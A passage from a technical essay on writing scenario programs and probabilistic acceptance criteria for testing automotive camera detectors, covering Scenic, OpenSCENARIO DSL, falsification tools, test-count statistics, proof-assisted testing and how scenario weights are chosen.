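            position(gap, behind: v2, at: start)
```

The `keep` lines are constraints. The block under `do` makes both cars drive at the same time, with `v1`, the camera car, starting behind `v2` in the same lane. The constraints on lane and distance apply only at the start, so `v1` may later fall back to 60 metres or overtake.

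In Scenic, the corresponding still scene is:

```
rain = Discrete({0: 0.7, 1: 0.3})
gap = Range(10, 40) * (1 - rain) + Range(30, 40) * rain
param rainLevel = rain
ego = new Car
new Car ahead of ego by gap
```

Adding the constraint `not rain or gap >= 30m` to a Scenic program would make wet scenes rarer, as the previous section showed. The OpenSCENARIO DSL version doesn't specify a share of wet scenes, so the constraint has no such effect there. A requirement with a failure rate also has no definite meaning in that version until somebody specifies how often it rains. Bartocci and colleagues note that OpenSCENARIO DSL scenarios can include probabilistic variations but are complete without them.

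A Scenic author cannot leave the probabilities unspecified. The program above makes every dry gap between 10 and 40 metres equally likely, even if the author doesn't know how drivers space themselves and only meant to give a range. Some researchers add probabilities to an ontology, a taxonomy that also records how its categories relate, but they also need a source for those probabilities.

None of the three versions mentions fog, and the effect of that omission depends on the notation. In ASAM's concept document, an ODD author must choose between a permissive mode, which allows everything the text does not exclude, and a restrictive mode, which allows only what the text includes. Thick fog is therefore in the ODD only in the permissive mode. In OpenSCENARIO DSL, anything the model of the world can vary may vary unless a constraint fixes it, so fog is included if the model has it. In Scenic,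 the answer depends on the world library and the simulator, which may pick the weather at random or always supply a clear day. An author can set a parameter for fog, but the language does not prompt them to.

### Can anyone decide whether a scene is included?

*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) classifies scenario descriptions by what their writer specifies. A *concrete scenario* assigns a complete scene to every moment in a span of time. A *logical scenario* lists parameters and their ranges, and a model of how things move turns each choice of values into a concrete scenario. An *abstract scenario* is a formula in a temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". The formula selects some of the concrete scenarios that a model of the world allows.

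Abstract scenarios can be much shorter than logical ones. Neurohr and colleagues describe a country road on which three cars are stuck behind a tractor, with two more cars coming the other way. Their *traffic sequence chart*, a diagram with an exact logical meaning, constrains only the beginning and the end, by which time the three cars must have passed the tractor. The cars can overtake in 6 orders, finish in 6 orders, and fit around the oncoming traffic in 10 ways, which gives 360 combinations. A logical scenario would need parameters for all 360. Neurohr and colleagues also prove that abstract scenarios can describe sets too large for any logical scenario, but they doubt that this difference matters in practice.

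The two classes differ more in how hard it is to decide whether a given scenario belongs to them. For an abstract scenario, a tool can evaluate the formula on a recording, which takes little computation if the formula is in linear temporal logic and the recording is finite. Deciding whether any recording could satisfy a formula is harder. That problem is PSPACE-complete, so in practice known methods can take time exponential in the length of the formula.

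To check whether a recording belongs to a logical scenario, one has to find parameter values that could have produced it. In an easy case from Neurohr and colleagues, a car starts at position 0 and drives at a constant speed between 1 and 3, so a recording of a car at speed 2 belongs. They compare the difficulty when the motion model is unknown to that of solving a non-linear partial differential equation.

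Scenic doesn't fit neatly into either class. Neurohr and colleagues discuss it among the languages for abstract scenarios, while Bartocci and colleagues call it operational because its users describe how to build a scenario. Each description fits part of the language. A `require` line is a constraint that a tool can evaluate on any scene. A line such as `gap = ...` is a step in generating a scene, so testing whether a given scene belongs means working out whether any random values could have produced it. In the program above, a 25-metre gap in the rain is impossible, because rain sets `rain` to 1, which leaves only the second range, from 30 to 40 metres. That check takes one line of arithmetic, but the same check for a winding road with a dozen cars of random models involves many more random values, and the positions of the cars depend on the map.

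A supplier may also need to know whether one scenario contains another. Suppose it has tested a detector against the YAML definition above, and a new customer asks only for dry roads and gaps of 15 to 35 metres in the same lane. The supplier can use a solver to look for a situation that satisfies the customer's definition but violates the YAML definition. No such situation exists, so the new definition lies within the old one. In linear temporal logic, checking containment is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula can be satisfied. For more expressive logics, such as a 2011 logic for proving the safety of motorway traffic, no algorithm can answer every question of this kind. For two Scenic programs, a tester could generate scenes from one and check whether they belong to the other. A single scene that doesn't belong disproves containment, but the tester could miss such a scene even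 after generating a thousand.

These results favour tables and constraints for a requirement that covers every scene, as long as the attributes are few and simple. They don't help with a requirement about frequencies.

### Running a declarative scenario

A scenario written as constraints needs a tool to turn it into simulations. Commercial tools can do this for OpenSCENARIO DSL, but Bartocci and colleagues found no open-source one, so they built RoadLogic. It converts the scenario into a sequence of goals and divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide. A solver then finds a plan that moves each vehicle from cell to cell in steps of about one second. A motion planner, software that computes drivable paths, turns the plan into smooth driving. A monitor then compares the result with the original scenario, and RoadLogic discards any run that does not comply.

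Bartocci and colleagues tried RoadLogic on seven scenarios, such as following, overtaking and avoiding a parked car. All 70 runs in their basic experiment complied with their scenarios, and most took only minutes to generate. But the runs for any one scenario looked much alike, because the solver tends to make a new plan by changing only the last step of the previous one. To get more variety, they drew starting distances and other parameters at random from given ranges and generated 50 runs per scenario. These runs were more diverse, but some violated the scenario and others timed out.

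The scenes in a test therefore depend heavily on the tool, even when the text of the scenario is fixed. The random draws define a probability distribution that is not written in the scenario. RoadLogic also adds driving rules, including one against changing lanes twice in quick succession. It does not plan a swerve across two lanes, even though a driver who did this would satisfy the overtaking scenario. Bartocci and colleagues ask which of these rules belong in the scenario and which a tool should apply everywhere. A Scenic author faces the same question about the world library.

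One RoadLogic run revealed a gap in the overtaking scenario, which required `v1` to start behind `v2` in the same lane, move to the lane on its left, get ahead, and finish in front of `v2` in the same lane. The run met all these conditions, but `v1` never returned to its original lane. Instead, `v2` moved left behind it. Bartocci and colleagues fixed this by adding constraints on the lane of `v2`. Finding scenes that the text allows but its author did not intend is useful for reviewing any definition.

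RoadLogic runs in CommonRoad, a motion-planning framework, so it produces vehicle paths but no images and cannot yet be used to test a camera.

### Why one team chose Scenic, and what it cost them

In *VAST*, Ito and Azumi (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, with and without information from roadside sensors. They needed many dangerous encounters at a junction where buildings block the view. They chose Scenic because its core features include random distributions and both hard and soft constraints, it is based on Python, and they found it easier to read than either version of OpenSCENARIO.

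The industry formats already worked with the rest of Ito and Azumi's software, but Scenic did not. Their scenario runner accepted only OpenSCENARIO 1.2, an older format for step-by-step instructions, so they wrote a new interpreter. Scenic reads road maps in the OpenDRIVE format, but Autoware and its simulator use Lanelet2, so Ito and Azumi also had to write a module that rebuilds roads, junctions, pavements, crossings and the direction of traffic from the Lanelet2 map. Scenic's constraints about places on the map did not work until they had done so.

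With the other vehicle placed anywhere on its approach road and released after a random delay, 10 of 25 runs produced a near miss or another event that met the study's threshold for danger. Restricting the vehicle to a band near the junction and releasing it as the test car approached raised this to 20 of 25, and cut the average time to find one such event from 260 to 110 seconds. This is good evidence that well-chosen constraints save simulation time, but little evidence about Scenic in particular, since both sets of runs used it. An author could have written the same restriction in OpenSCENARIO DSL.

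The best argument for the industry formats is that other organisations can use them. Volkswagen, Bosch and Foretellix helped write OpenODD, and according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a Volkswagen engineer has described how the group's autonomous-mobility business is using it. ASAM also points out that a team can write its ODD and its scenarios in the same language. Scenic's advantage is that it defines exact probabilities and has a free tool that samples from them, which is hard to replace when a requirement includes a failure rate. A team can also use both, with a YAML definition that assessors read and a Scenic program that generates the tests. A solver could then check each generated scene against the YAML definition.

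### What standards and regulators ask for

Three standards cover most of the hazards in a perception requirement, and the editions described here all leave the choice of notation to the developer. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example when a camera works as designed but cannot see through spray. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards and search for dangerous scenarios that are not yet known. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends safety engineering to machine-learned components and their data. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), on cybersecurity, requires developers to identify threat scenarios and possible attack paths, and to rate how feasible each attack is.

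The June 2026 vote at the United Nations produced two sets of rules with similar content. One is a global technical regulation, now No. 26, which each country must put into effect through its own procedures, as Sidley explains. China is already preparing mandatory national standards that build on it, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The other is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and it will count as adopted unless countries object within six months. That period was still running in early December. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the rules take effect in January 2027.

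The global regulation requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and to present a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Sidley notes that the draft relied on this kind of assurance instead of explicit performance figures. An amendment proposed in June would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain (GlobalAutoRegs). For a scenario program, the toolchain would include the simulator.

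Paragraph 7.3.2.14 is the part of Regulation 185 that comes closest to describing a perturbation space. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* paraphrases it as requiring manufacturers to describe how they select scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and to use appropriate techniques to explore the range of parameters. Foretellix sells tools for this work, so it has an interest in reading the rule strictly. Even in its account, the rule requires a documented approach but no particular language, so a manufacturer could offer a program, a table or prose.

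The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles come closer to a common definition. According to the European Commission, they set parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities use, and criteria for judging simulation results. A scenario program could take its ranges from these parameters.

Regulators are also still working on how to describe an ODD. In April 2026, WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, proposed that the guidance on the UN rules recognise dependencies between the values of attributes as well as between the attributes themselves (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). The longer gap in rain is a dependency of this kind, and a table with separate rows for weather and distance would leave it out.

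## Writing the requirement and its pass criterion

Suppose a customer asks for a front camera that detects a stopped car ahead by the time it is 50 metres away. The following Scenic program, `stopped_car.scenic`, defines the conditions:

```
param map = localPath('Town04.xodr')
param carla_map = 'Town04'
model scenic.simulators.carla.model

gap = Range(10, 50)
side = Range(-1.5, 1.5)
time = Discrete({'Noon': 0.8, 'Sunset': 0.2})
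rain = Discrete({'Clear': 0.7, 'SoftRain': 0.2, 'HardRain': 0.1})
param weather = rain + time

lane = Uniform(*network.lanes)
ego = new Car on lane.centerline,
    with blueprint 'vehicle.lincoln.mkz_2017'
lead = new Car offset by (side, gap), facing roadDirection,
    with blueprint Uniform('vehicle.tesla.model3',
        'vehicle.mini.cooper_s', 'vehicle.nissan.patrol')
require lead.position in lane
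```

The first three lines load a road map and the world library for CARLA. The program places the centre of the stopped car 10 to 50 metres ahead of the ego car's centre and up to 1.5 metres to either side. Scenic treats both cars as 2 metres wide by default, so the stopped car always blocks at least half a metre of the ego car's path. A *blueprint* is CARLA's name for a car model. Neither car has a behaviour, so both stand still and each scene needs only one image. The weights for time and rain are placeholders until somebody finds evidence for them.

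The `weather` line joins two randomly chosen words to form the name of one of six CARLA weather presets, such as "HardRainSunset". Without this line, Scenic's CARLA library would choose among all the presets with equal probability. CARLA's presets set the fog along with the rest of the weather, so thick fog is in the perturbation space only if one of these six presets includes it. The supplier and customer who disagreed about fog can now check those presets for the answer.

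The last line keeps the stopped car in the ego car's lane where the road bends or ends. It also changes the probabilities, as the limit on distance did in the rain program. On a straight lane 100 metres long, a random starting point leaves room for a 10-metre gap 90 per cent of the time but for a 50-metre gap only 50 per cent, so the shortest gaps are nearly twice as common as the longest. Distant cars are probably the hardest to detect, so the constraint makes the test easier. On a lane two kilometres long, the effect almost disappears.

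### What counts as detecting the car

A detector outputs labelled boxes. *Intersection over union*, or IoU, measures how well a box fits: it is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not touch. For a scene *s*, let IoU(*s*) be the best match between the stopped car's true box, which the simulator supplies, and any box that the detector labels as a vehicle. The property is then

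φ(*s*): IoU(*s*) ≥ 0.5

The program generates gaps from 10 to 50 metres, so the camera has to detect the car throughout that range. A looser reading of "by 50 metres" would let the camera detect the car once at 60 metres and lose it at 45. When the cars are moving, the strict requirement is `always (gap <= 50 implies detected)`, and the looser one is `gap >= 50 until detected`.

The property cannot go in a `require` line because that would discard the failures. The example in VerifAI's *Basic Usage* instead uses a `record` statement to save the final distance between two objects, and separate code checks that this distance is more than 1 metre.

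Several other choices affect the result, so the requirement has to fix them too.

| Item | Value in the example | What could otherwise change |
|---|---|---|
| Program and options | `stopped_car.scenic`, with no command-line overrides | `--param` can replace the weather, and `--model` the whole world library |
| Map | Town04 road file | Bends and lane lengths, and therefore the mix of gaps |
| Language and world library | Scenic 3.1.1 and its CARLA library | Default sizes, and the meaning of constraints |
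| Simulator | CARLA 0.9.15 | Car models, weather presets and image rendering |
| System | Camera position, resolution and detector version | The picture, and how the detector responds |
| Property | φ, with IoU of at least 0.5 | Which detections count |

The interface code between Scenic and CARLA can also change a scene. In one published version, if the simulator lacks a requested car model, the interface can substitute an older one and issue only a warning. The same code reads a car's real dimensions when the simulation starts, after Scenic has checked the scene using a default car 4.5 metres long. The parties should also keep the generated scenes so that both can examine the same failure. Scenic can store each scene as a short sequence of bytes and restore it later.

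### Every scene, or nearly every scene

An acceptance criterion can use the program in two ways. The *worst-case* reading requires the property to hold in every scene in the support:

φ(*s*) for every *s* in the support

The *probabilistic* reading requires it to hold with at least probability *p* when the program draws the scene, and requires the tester to show this at a confidence level *c*:

Pr[φ(*s*)] ≥ *p*, at confidence *c*

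Suppose a detector misses every car more than 45 metres away in hard rain at sunset, and no others. Hard rain has probability 0.1, sunset has probability 0.2, and a gap above 45 metres has probability 0.125 if the lane constraint has no effect. The detector therefore misses 0.25 per cent of cars. It fails the worst-case requirement but meets a probabilistic one that allows it to miss 0.5 per cent.

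The parties can use the worst-case reading without weather statistics, and it is suitable for modelling an attacker, who chooses the scene. But a single failure breaks the requirement, so a supplier could more reasonably accept this reading for a small part of the scenario space, such as cars within 20 metres at noon in clear weather, and the probabilistic reading for the rest.

### Searching for a failure

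*Falsification* is a directed search for a scene that violates the property. VerifAI is a free toolkit for this, which Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, built to work with Scenic programs. It runs a loop:

1. A sampler chooses values for the scene, such as the gap and the weather.
2. The simulator produces the scene and the system under test responds.
3. A monitor scores the response against the property.
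4. The sampler uses the score to choose the next values.

VerifAI saves the failures in an *error table* with a column for each variable, so an engineer can look for what the failures have in common.

A pass-or-fail result gives the sampler little to work with while every test passes. The monitor can instead return a *robustness value*, a number that is positive when the system meets the property and negative when it does not, and whose size shows by how much. A natural choice here is

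ρ(*s*) = IoU(*s*) − 0.5

An IoU of 0.83 gives 0.33, and an IoU of 0.31 gives −0.19. For a property over time, "always" takes the lowest value at any moment, and "eventually" takes the highest.

This ρ can fall from 0.35 to −0.5 without warning, because detectors usually drop any box whose confidence score is below a threshold, even if the box fits well. The author could guide the search with the confidence score and still use IoU to decide what counts as a failure. The limit for a violation should be 0. VerifAI's example configuration counts any value below 0.5 as a violation, which with this ρ would include every box that is not a perfect match.

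The samplers differ in whether they use the score. *Passive* samplers do not, whether they choose values at random or from a Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that covers a range evenly. *Active* samplers do. The cross-entropy sampler, for example, gradually shifts its choices towards values that scored badly. To use it for the gap, an author changes two lines:

```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
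gap = VerifaiRange(10, 50)
```

The test script also has to return each score to Scenic. According to Scenic's documentation, the sampled gaps then converge on the values with the lowest scores. They stay within the range set in the program but no longer follow its probabilities.

Active search can find faults that an engineer might not think to test for. Dreossi and colleagues tested a simulated car that had to steer around a broken-down car and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to change lanes when they were less than 15 metres away. The search varied the positions and angles of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the test car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the test car changed lanes too late and crashed.

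A search that finds no violation proves little, because the sampler may have missed the scenarios that cause one. A worst-case requirement for a camera therefore needs a practical pass rule, such as "no violation in 5,000 simulations with this sampler and these settings". ScenicRules is a recent framework for testing driving systems against ranked traffic rules. Its guide, *Falsification of Driving Systems*, puts most of the details such a rule depends on in one configuration file, which specifies the map, simulator, sampler, random seed and number of samples. A supplier could deliver this file with its results.

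### How many random tests are enough

For the probabilistic reading, the tester draws scenes at random from the program and counts the misses. Suppose the permitted miss rate is ε. A detector that misses at least that often will pass *n* independent tests in a row with a probability of at most (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a confidence of *c*, this probability must be no more than 1 − *c*, so

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − ε)

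Showing a miss rate of at most 0.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence takes ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 = 597.6, or 598, tests without a miss. For 0.1 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence, it takes ln 0.001 / ln 0.999 = 6,904.3, or 6,905. The confidence level describes the test procedure. In the first case, a detector whose true miss rate is 0.5 per cent or more will pass at most 5 per cent of the time. This does not mean that a detector that passed has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the limit.

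A failure-free test is also hard on good detectors. One that misses 0.1 per cent of cars, a fifth of the permitted rate, has only a 55 per cent chance of getting through 598 tests without a miss. Allowing a few misses in a longer test improves its chances and keeps the same 95 per cent confidence:

| Misses allowed | Tests needed | Chance that a detector with a 0.1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
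| 0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | 947 | 76% |
| 2 | 1,258 | 87% |

The parties have to choose a row before testing. If the supplier plans 598 tests, sees one miss and extends the run to 947, a detector that misses exactly 0.5 per cent of cars has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. Repeating the whole test with ten different random seeds gives such a detector about a 40 per cent chance of at least one run of 598 tests without a miss. The customer should therefore choose the seed, after the supplier has delivered the detector.

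The requirement can now read:

> The detector shall report the stopped car, with an IoU of at least 0.5, in at least 99.5 per cent of scenes drawn at random from `stopped_car.scenic`. The supplier shall show this at 95 per cent confidence, with the numbers of tests and permitted misses agreed in advance.

### Why search results do not count

The sample-size formula assumes that the tester draws every scene independently from the program's distribution. An active sampler violates this assumption because it uses earlier scores to choose later scenes and draws them from a different distribution.

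The resulting error can make a detector look worse or better than it is. A search might quickly find that the detector described earlier fails in hard rain at sunset, and run half its tests there. It would then report a miss rate near 50 per cent for a detector that misses 0.25 per cent of cars. Or the search might use 500 of its 598 tests on very close cars, because their boxes fit slightly worse, and find no misses among them. If the other 98 scenes are random, a detector that misses 1 per cent of cars, twice the permitted rate, has a 37 per cent chance of showing no misses in them. With 598 random scenes, that chance would be 0.2 per cent.

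Halton sampling covers the range evenly, but it does not qualify either because its points are not independent. Scenic uses Halton sampling by default for values that VerifAI samples, so a tester who has written `VerifaiRange` needs to change it back to `Range` before the acceptance test.

A published result can leave the sampling method unclear. Dreossi and colleagues tested a controller that balances a pole on a cart and found 38 failures in 1,000 tests. According to a caption, the tests were randomly sampled, but according to the text, a reward function guided the sampling. The 3.8 per cent is an estimate of the failure rate only if the caption is right, since otherwise it describes only the tests that the search chose.

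A supplier can use both methods by first searching for failures and repairing the detector, then running the acceptance test on new random scenes. Reusing the old scenes would mainly show that the repairs worked on the scenes that prompted them.

### Replacing some tests with proofs

Random tests take time, and engineers may already have good evidence for some conditions. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) combines tests, proofs and assumptions about a system in a Scenic environment. The tool uses *assume-guarantee contracts*, each with an assumption *A* and a guarantee *G*. A run satisfies a contract if *G* holds whenever *A* does. For example, a contract for a laser sensor might guarantee accurate distances, assuming there is no rain or snow.

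To test a contract, ScenicProver draws a fixed number of independent scenes and computes a *Clopper-Pearson* lower bound on the success rate. If *k* of *n* tests succeed, the bound is the success rate at which *k* or more successes would have probability 1 − *c*. If all *n* succeed, the bound is (1 − *c*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is the failure-free formula rearranged. If the user supplies a proof of a contract instead, the proof checker Lean 4 verifies it. Users can also assume a contract, which the final report labels as assumed.

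Vin and colleagues first applied this to a simplified emergency braking system, which must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. The system takes the median of three distance estimates, from a radar, a laser and a camera. They assumed that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate in clear air. When the car is that wide and the air is clear, the median is therefore also accurate to within 0.1 metres. This reasoning covered 35 per cent of scenes without simulation, so they used all their testing time on the rest.

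After 8 hours, ScenicProver gave a lower bound of 94.59 per cent on the probability that the car keeps its distance, compared with 91.55 per cent for a plain test of the whole perception system, both at 99.8 per cent confidence. Both figures assume that the speedometer is perfect and that full braking works as expected at least 99 per cent of the time. The braking assumption lowers the bound by one percentage point, because the tool adds the failure probabilities of the parts. Both figures apply only at speeds up to 5.4 metres per second, about 19 km/h.

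Vin and colleagues report that the plain test found 220 failures in 3,594 valid runs (6.1 per cent), and the combined analysis found 197 failures in 5,519 runs (3.6 per cent). The second run total includes the scenes counted as passes because of the proof. If the two methods describe the same system and the assumptions hold in the simulator, the rates should be about equal, and the plain test should have found about 130 failures. The difference is too large to be chance. Perhaps the simulated sensors sometimes failed to meet their guarantees in the plain test, or the two sets of runs differed in some other way. Most of this improvement comes from the lower failure rate, and only about half a percentage point comes from having more runs to count.

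In Vin and colleagues' second case, a simulated drone has to fly along a wall in the wind without coming within a metre of the wall or the floor. They assumed limits on the errors of its satellite positioning and visual tracking under good conditions, and on how far the wind pushes it off course. The good conditions covered 53 per cent of scenes. After 8 hours, the analysis combining proof and testing gave a lower bound of 99.81 per cent on the probability of a pass, against 99.61 per cent for testing alone, both at 99.9 per cent confidence. No run failed under either method. The combined analysis simulated 1,738 flights, about as many as the 1,752 in testing alone, but could count 3,718 passes because the proof covered the others.

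Writing the proofs takes less work than it used to. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the braking proofs by hand, but used the AI coding tool Claude Code to write the drone proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks handwritten and AI-written proofs in the same way.

The benefit is limited for the stopped-car requirement. The "camera" in the braking example processes no images, because the simulation just adds a little random noise to the true distance. It is also the only sensor without a guarantee. A supplier of an image detector likewise has no trustworthy guarantee for any part of the space, so it has to test all of it. The approach is more useful to a carmaker that combines the camera with other sensors, but the guarantees apply to the simulated system and may not hold on the road.

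### From structured English to a formula

Engineers who write requirements often have no training in logic. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, extended FRET, a free NASA tool that turns restricted English into formulas, so that it can handle probabilities. In its format, the stopped-car requirement could be:

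```
whenever car_ahead Detector shall with probability >= 0.995
at the next timepoint satisfy detected
```

Following their translation rules, this becomes:

```
P>=1[G (car_ahead => P>=0.995[X detected])]
```

The notation is PCTL*, a probabilistic temporal logic. `G` means "always", `X` means "at the next step", and `P>=0.995[...]` means the part in brackets has a probability of at least 0.995.

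Mavridou and colleagues considered putting the probability at the start of the requirement, where it would also cover the condition: "with probability at least 0.995, if a car is ahead, the detector reports it". If only 0.4 per cent of scenes contained a stopped car, a detector that never reported anything would satisfy the if-then statement in 99.6 per cent of scenes and so pass. In the version they chose, the probability applies only once the condition is met. The problem would arise in a program for general traffic, but not in `stopped_car.scenic`, where every scene contains a stopped car.

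The formula is also stricter than the requirement in the previous sections because it requires 99.5 per cent in every state where a car is ahead. If the states record the weather and the gap, a detector that misses distant cars in hard rain at sunset fails, even if its average over the whole program is high enough. The customer may want this. A tester could partly check it by requiring 598 tests without a failure for each of the six weather presets, 3,588 in all. A customer who wants the average has to apply the probability from a starting point before the program draws the scene.

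Mavridou and colleagues tried the tool on 21 requirements from the aerospace company RTX, for a system that helps aircraft taxi, take off and land. The tool could express all 21, of which 19 were probabilistic. Confirming that the formulas matched what the engineers meant took about 30 hours of discussion over several months. Across all their sources, including these 21, the tool could express 334 of 391 requirements. Most of the others needed forms of timing that FRET does not support, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units".

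Translation does not catch every mistake. In the original English, one of the published RTX examples requires a detector to report an obstacle on the runway before the aircraft gets too close, "with probability greater than 0.99%". The structured version and the formula both have 0.9999, or 99.99 per cent. The higher figure is almost certainly the intended one, but somebody had to notice the difference when rewriting the sentence.

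PCTL* formulas also don't include a confidence level. RTX checked its requirements against a mathematical model of the system, from which software can calculate probabilities directly. Nobody has such a model of a neural network processing rendered images, so a camera requirement needs a confidence level and a scenario program in addition to the formula.

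## Choosing the probabilities

The stopped-car requirement allows the detector to miss the car in up to 0.5 per cent of scenes drawn from `stopped_car.scenic`. This limit applies to the average over weather, lighting and distance, and the program's weights for weather and time of day are still placeholders.

Suppose the parties add night to the program, and the detector's true miss rates are 0.2 per cent in clear weather, 0.5 per cent in rain by day and 4 per cent in rain at night. The supplier believes these conditions make up 80, 15 and 5 per cent of encounters with stopped cars. The customer, who operates in a wetter country, believes the shares are 60, 25 and 15 per cent.

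| Condition | Miss rate | Supplier's weight | Contribution | Customer's weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.2% | 80% | 0.160% | 60% | 0.120% |
| Rain by day | 0.5% | 15% | 0.075% | 25% | 0.125% |
| Rain at night | 4% | 5% | 0.200% | 15% | 0.600% |
| All scenes | | 100% | 0.435% | 100% | 0.845% |

The same detector meets the limit with the supplier's weights and exceeds it with the customer's. A much smaller difference in weights would also change the result. If the supplier moved weight from clear weather to rain at night, the average would exceed the 0.5 per cent limit once rain at night made up more than about 6.7 per cent of scenes. More testing cannot resolve the disagreement, because each party's results would converge on a different average.

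In Scenic, the supplier's weights are easy to write:

```
condition = Discrete({'clear': 80, 'rain': 15, 'rain at night': 5})
```

According to Scenic's *Distributions Reference*, the weights need not add up to 1, because only their proportions matter. Changing the 5 to 15 and leaving the other weights alone therefore gives probabilities of about 73, 14 and 14 per cent, and a miss rate of 0.76 per cent.

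### An early test in good and bad weather

Fremont and colleagues measured how weather and time of day affected SqueezeDet, a neural network that detects objects on the road. They trained it on 4,000 images from Grand Theft Auto V, each with one to four cars. Its *precision*, the share of reported boxes that match a car in the image, was 83.1 per cent on generic scenes, 85.7 per cent on sunny noon scenes and 72.8 per cent on rainy midnight scenes. The network would pass or fail a requirement for at least 80 per cent precision depending on the share of rainy midnight scenes in the test.

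The stopped-car requirement concerns missed cars, but precision measures false and badly placed boxes. *Recall*, the share of real cars that the network finds, is the relevant measure, and it varied little: 92.6 per cent on the generic scenes, 94.3 per cent on sunny noons and 92.8 per cent on rainy midnights. The generic test set contained 500 cars. In a set of that size, the difference between sun and rain amounts to seven or eight cars, which could easily be chance. It therefore makes sense to measure the miss rate in each condition before arguing about weights, because the weights don't matter if the rates are about equal.

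Fremont and colleagues suspected that the training images included too few rainy nights, because their library's default weights made rain less likely than sunshine. If they were right, weights that nobody had chosen for this purpose affected both the network and the test.

### Where weights come from

The best evidence is *exposure data*, records of how often vehicles like the customer's meet each condition. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) also lists traffic surveys, weather archives and expert estimates, with equal weights as the fallback when there is no credible information.

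Published statistics rarely measure exactly the probability that a requirement needs. For example, a weather archive gives the share of hours with rain, but the requirement needs the share of encounters with stopped cars that happen in rain. If it rains 10 per cent of the time and stopped cars are twice as common in rain, about 18 per cent of those encounters happen in rain.

Fleet records avoid this problem but may be too few to estimate the probabilities precisely. If a fleet has recorded 100 encounters with stopped cars, five of them in rain at night, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of that condition runs from 1.6 to 11.3 per cent. The detector meets the limit if the probability is 1.6 per cent but exceeds it if the probability is 11.3 per cent.

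Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine such records with expert opinion by treating the opinion as a number of extra observations. If *k* of *n* recorded encounters fall in a condition, and an expert's estimate *y* counts as *m* further encounters, the combined estimate is

(*my* + *k*) / (*m* + *n*)

Suppose experts estimate that 2 to 15 per cent of encounters occur in rain at night, and their opinion is given the weight of 5 to 20 recorded encounters. If 5 of 100 recorded encounters occurred in rain at night, the combined estimate lies between 4.5 and 6.7 per cent. This narrow range reflects only how far the experts' opinion can shift the estimate, and doesn't include the sampling error in the 100 records.

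The records also have to be independent of the tests. In the paper's numerical example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues deliberately gave the test suite extra bad weather, night driving and urban roads, yet its mix of conditions differs from the estimated mix on the road by less than 0.5 per cent. They appear to have used the suite's own 1,600 scenarios as the road observations, which would guarantee a close match.

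Scenario weights also apply only to a particular place and period. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) treats winter and summer in a single city as two distributions, each with its own failure probability. A detector whose average failure probability over the year is within the limit could still exceed that limit every January.

Separate statistics for rain and darkness also don't show how often the two coincide. `stopped_car.scenic` draws rain and time of day independently, which is an unstated assumption about the world. Suppose it rains in exactly 20 per cent of encounters and is dark in exactly 25 per cent. If the two are independent, 5 per cent of encounters happen in rain at night. But the same statistics would hold if it never rained at night, or if it rained only at night. Given the miss rates above, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.96 per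 cent.

### Uniform ranges are claims too

`Range` and `Uniform` fix a frequency for every condition, though authors who have no data often use them and regard the choice as neutral. The equal default weights for car models and weather in Scenic's CARLA library also fix frequencies.

The weights assigned to the six weather presets in `stopped_car.scenic` can change whether a detector passes. The program's placeholder weights give hard rain at sunset a probability of 2 per cent, while equal weights would give it 16.7 per cent. The previous section described a detector that misses cars more than 45 metres away in hard rain at sunset and no others. With equal weights, its miss rate would rise from 0.25 to 2.1 per cent, and it would fail.

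The effect of a uniform distribution also depends on which quantity the author makes uniform. Suppose the fog in a program can reduce visibility to anything between 50 and 1,000 metres. If the author makes visibility uniform, it falls below 100 metres in about 5 per cent of scenes. If the author instead makes fog density uniform, visibility falls below 100 metres in about 53 per cent of scenes, because density is inversely proportional to visibility. Both programs have the same support, and either author could claim to have assumed nothing about the probabilities.

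Some uniform ranges can be justified. A car that approaches a stopped vehicle at constant speed spends equal time at every distance, so `Range(10, 50)` describes the distances in its camera images fairly well. If the driver is already braking, the car spends more time at short distances, so those should have more weight.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey of statistical guarantees, advises readers to check whether a distribution arises from the problem itself or was constructed, for instance by sampling uniformly. A miss rate measured on a constructed distribution is valid for that distribution, but it does not estimate how often the detector will miss a car on the road. A comment beside each weight that gives its source, or states that it has none, would let a reviewer tell which kind of distribution was used.

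### Completing a distribution from partial knowledge

Authors often know how common each condition is and roughly how the conditions are connected, but have no figures for the combinations. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) proposes a way to fill in the missing figures.

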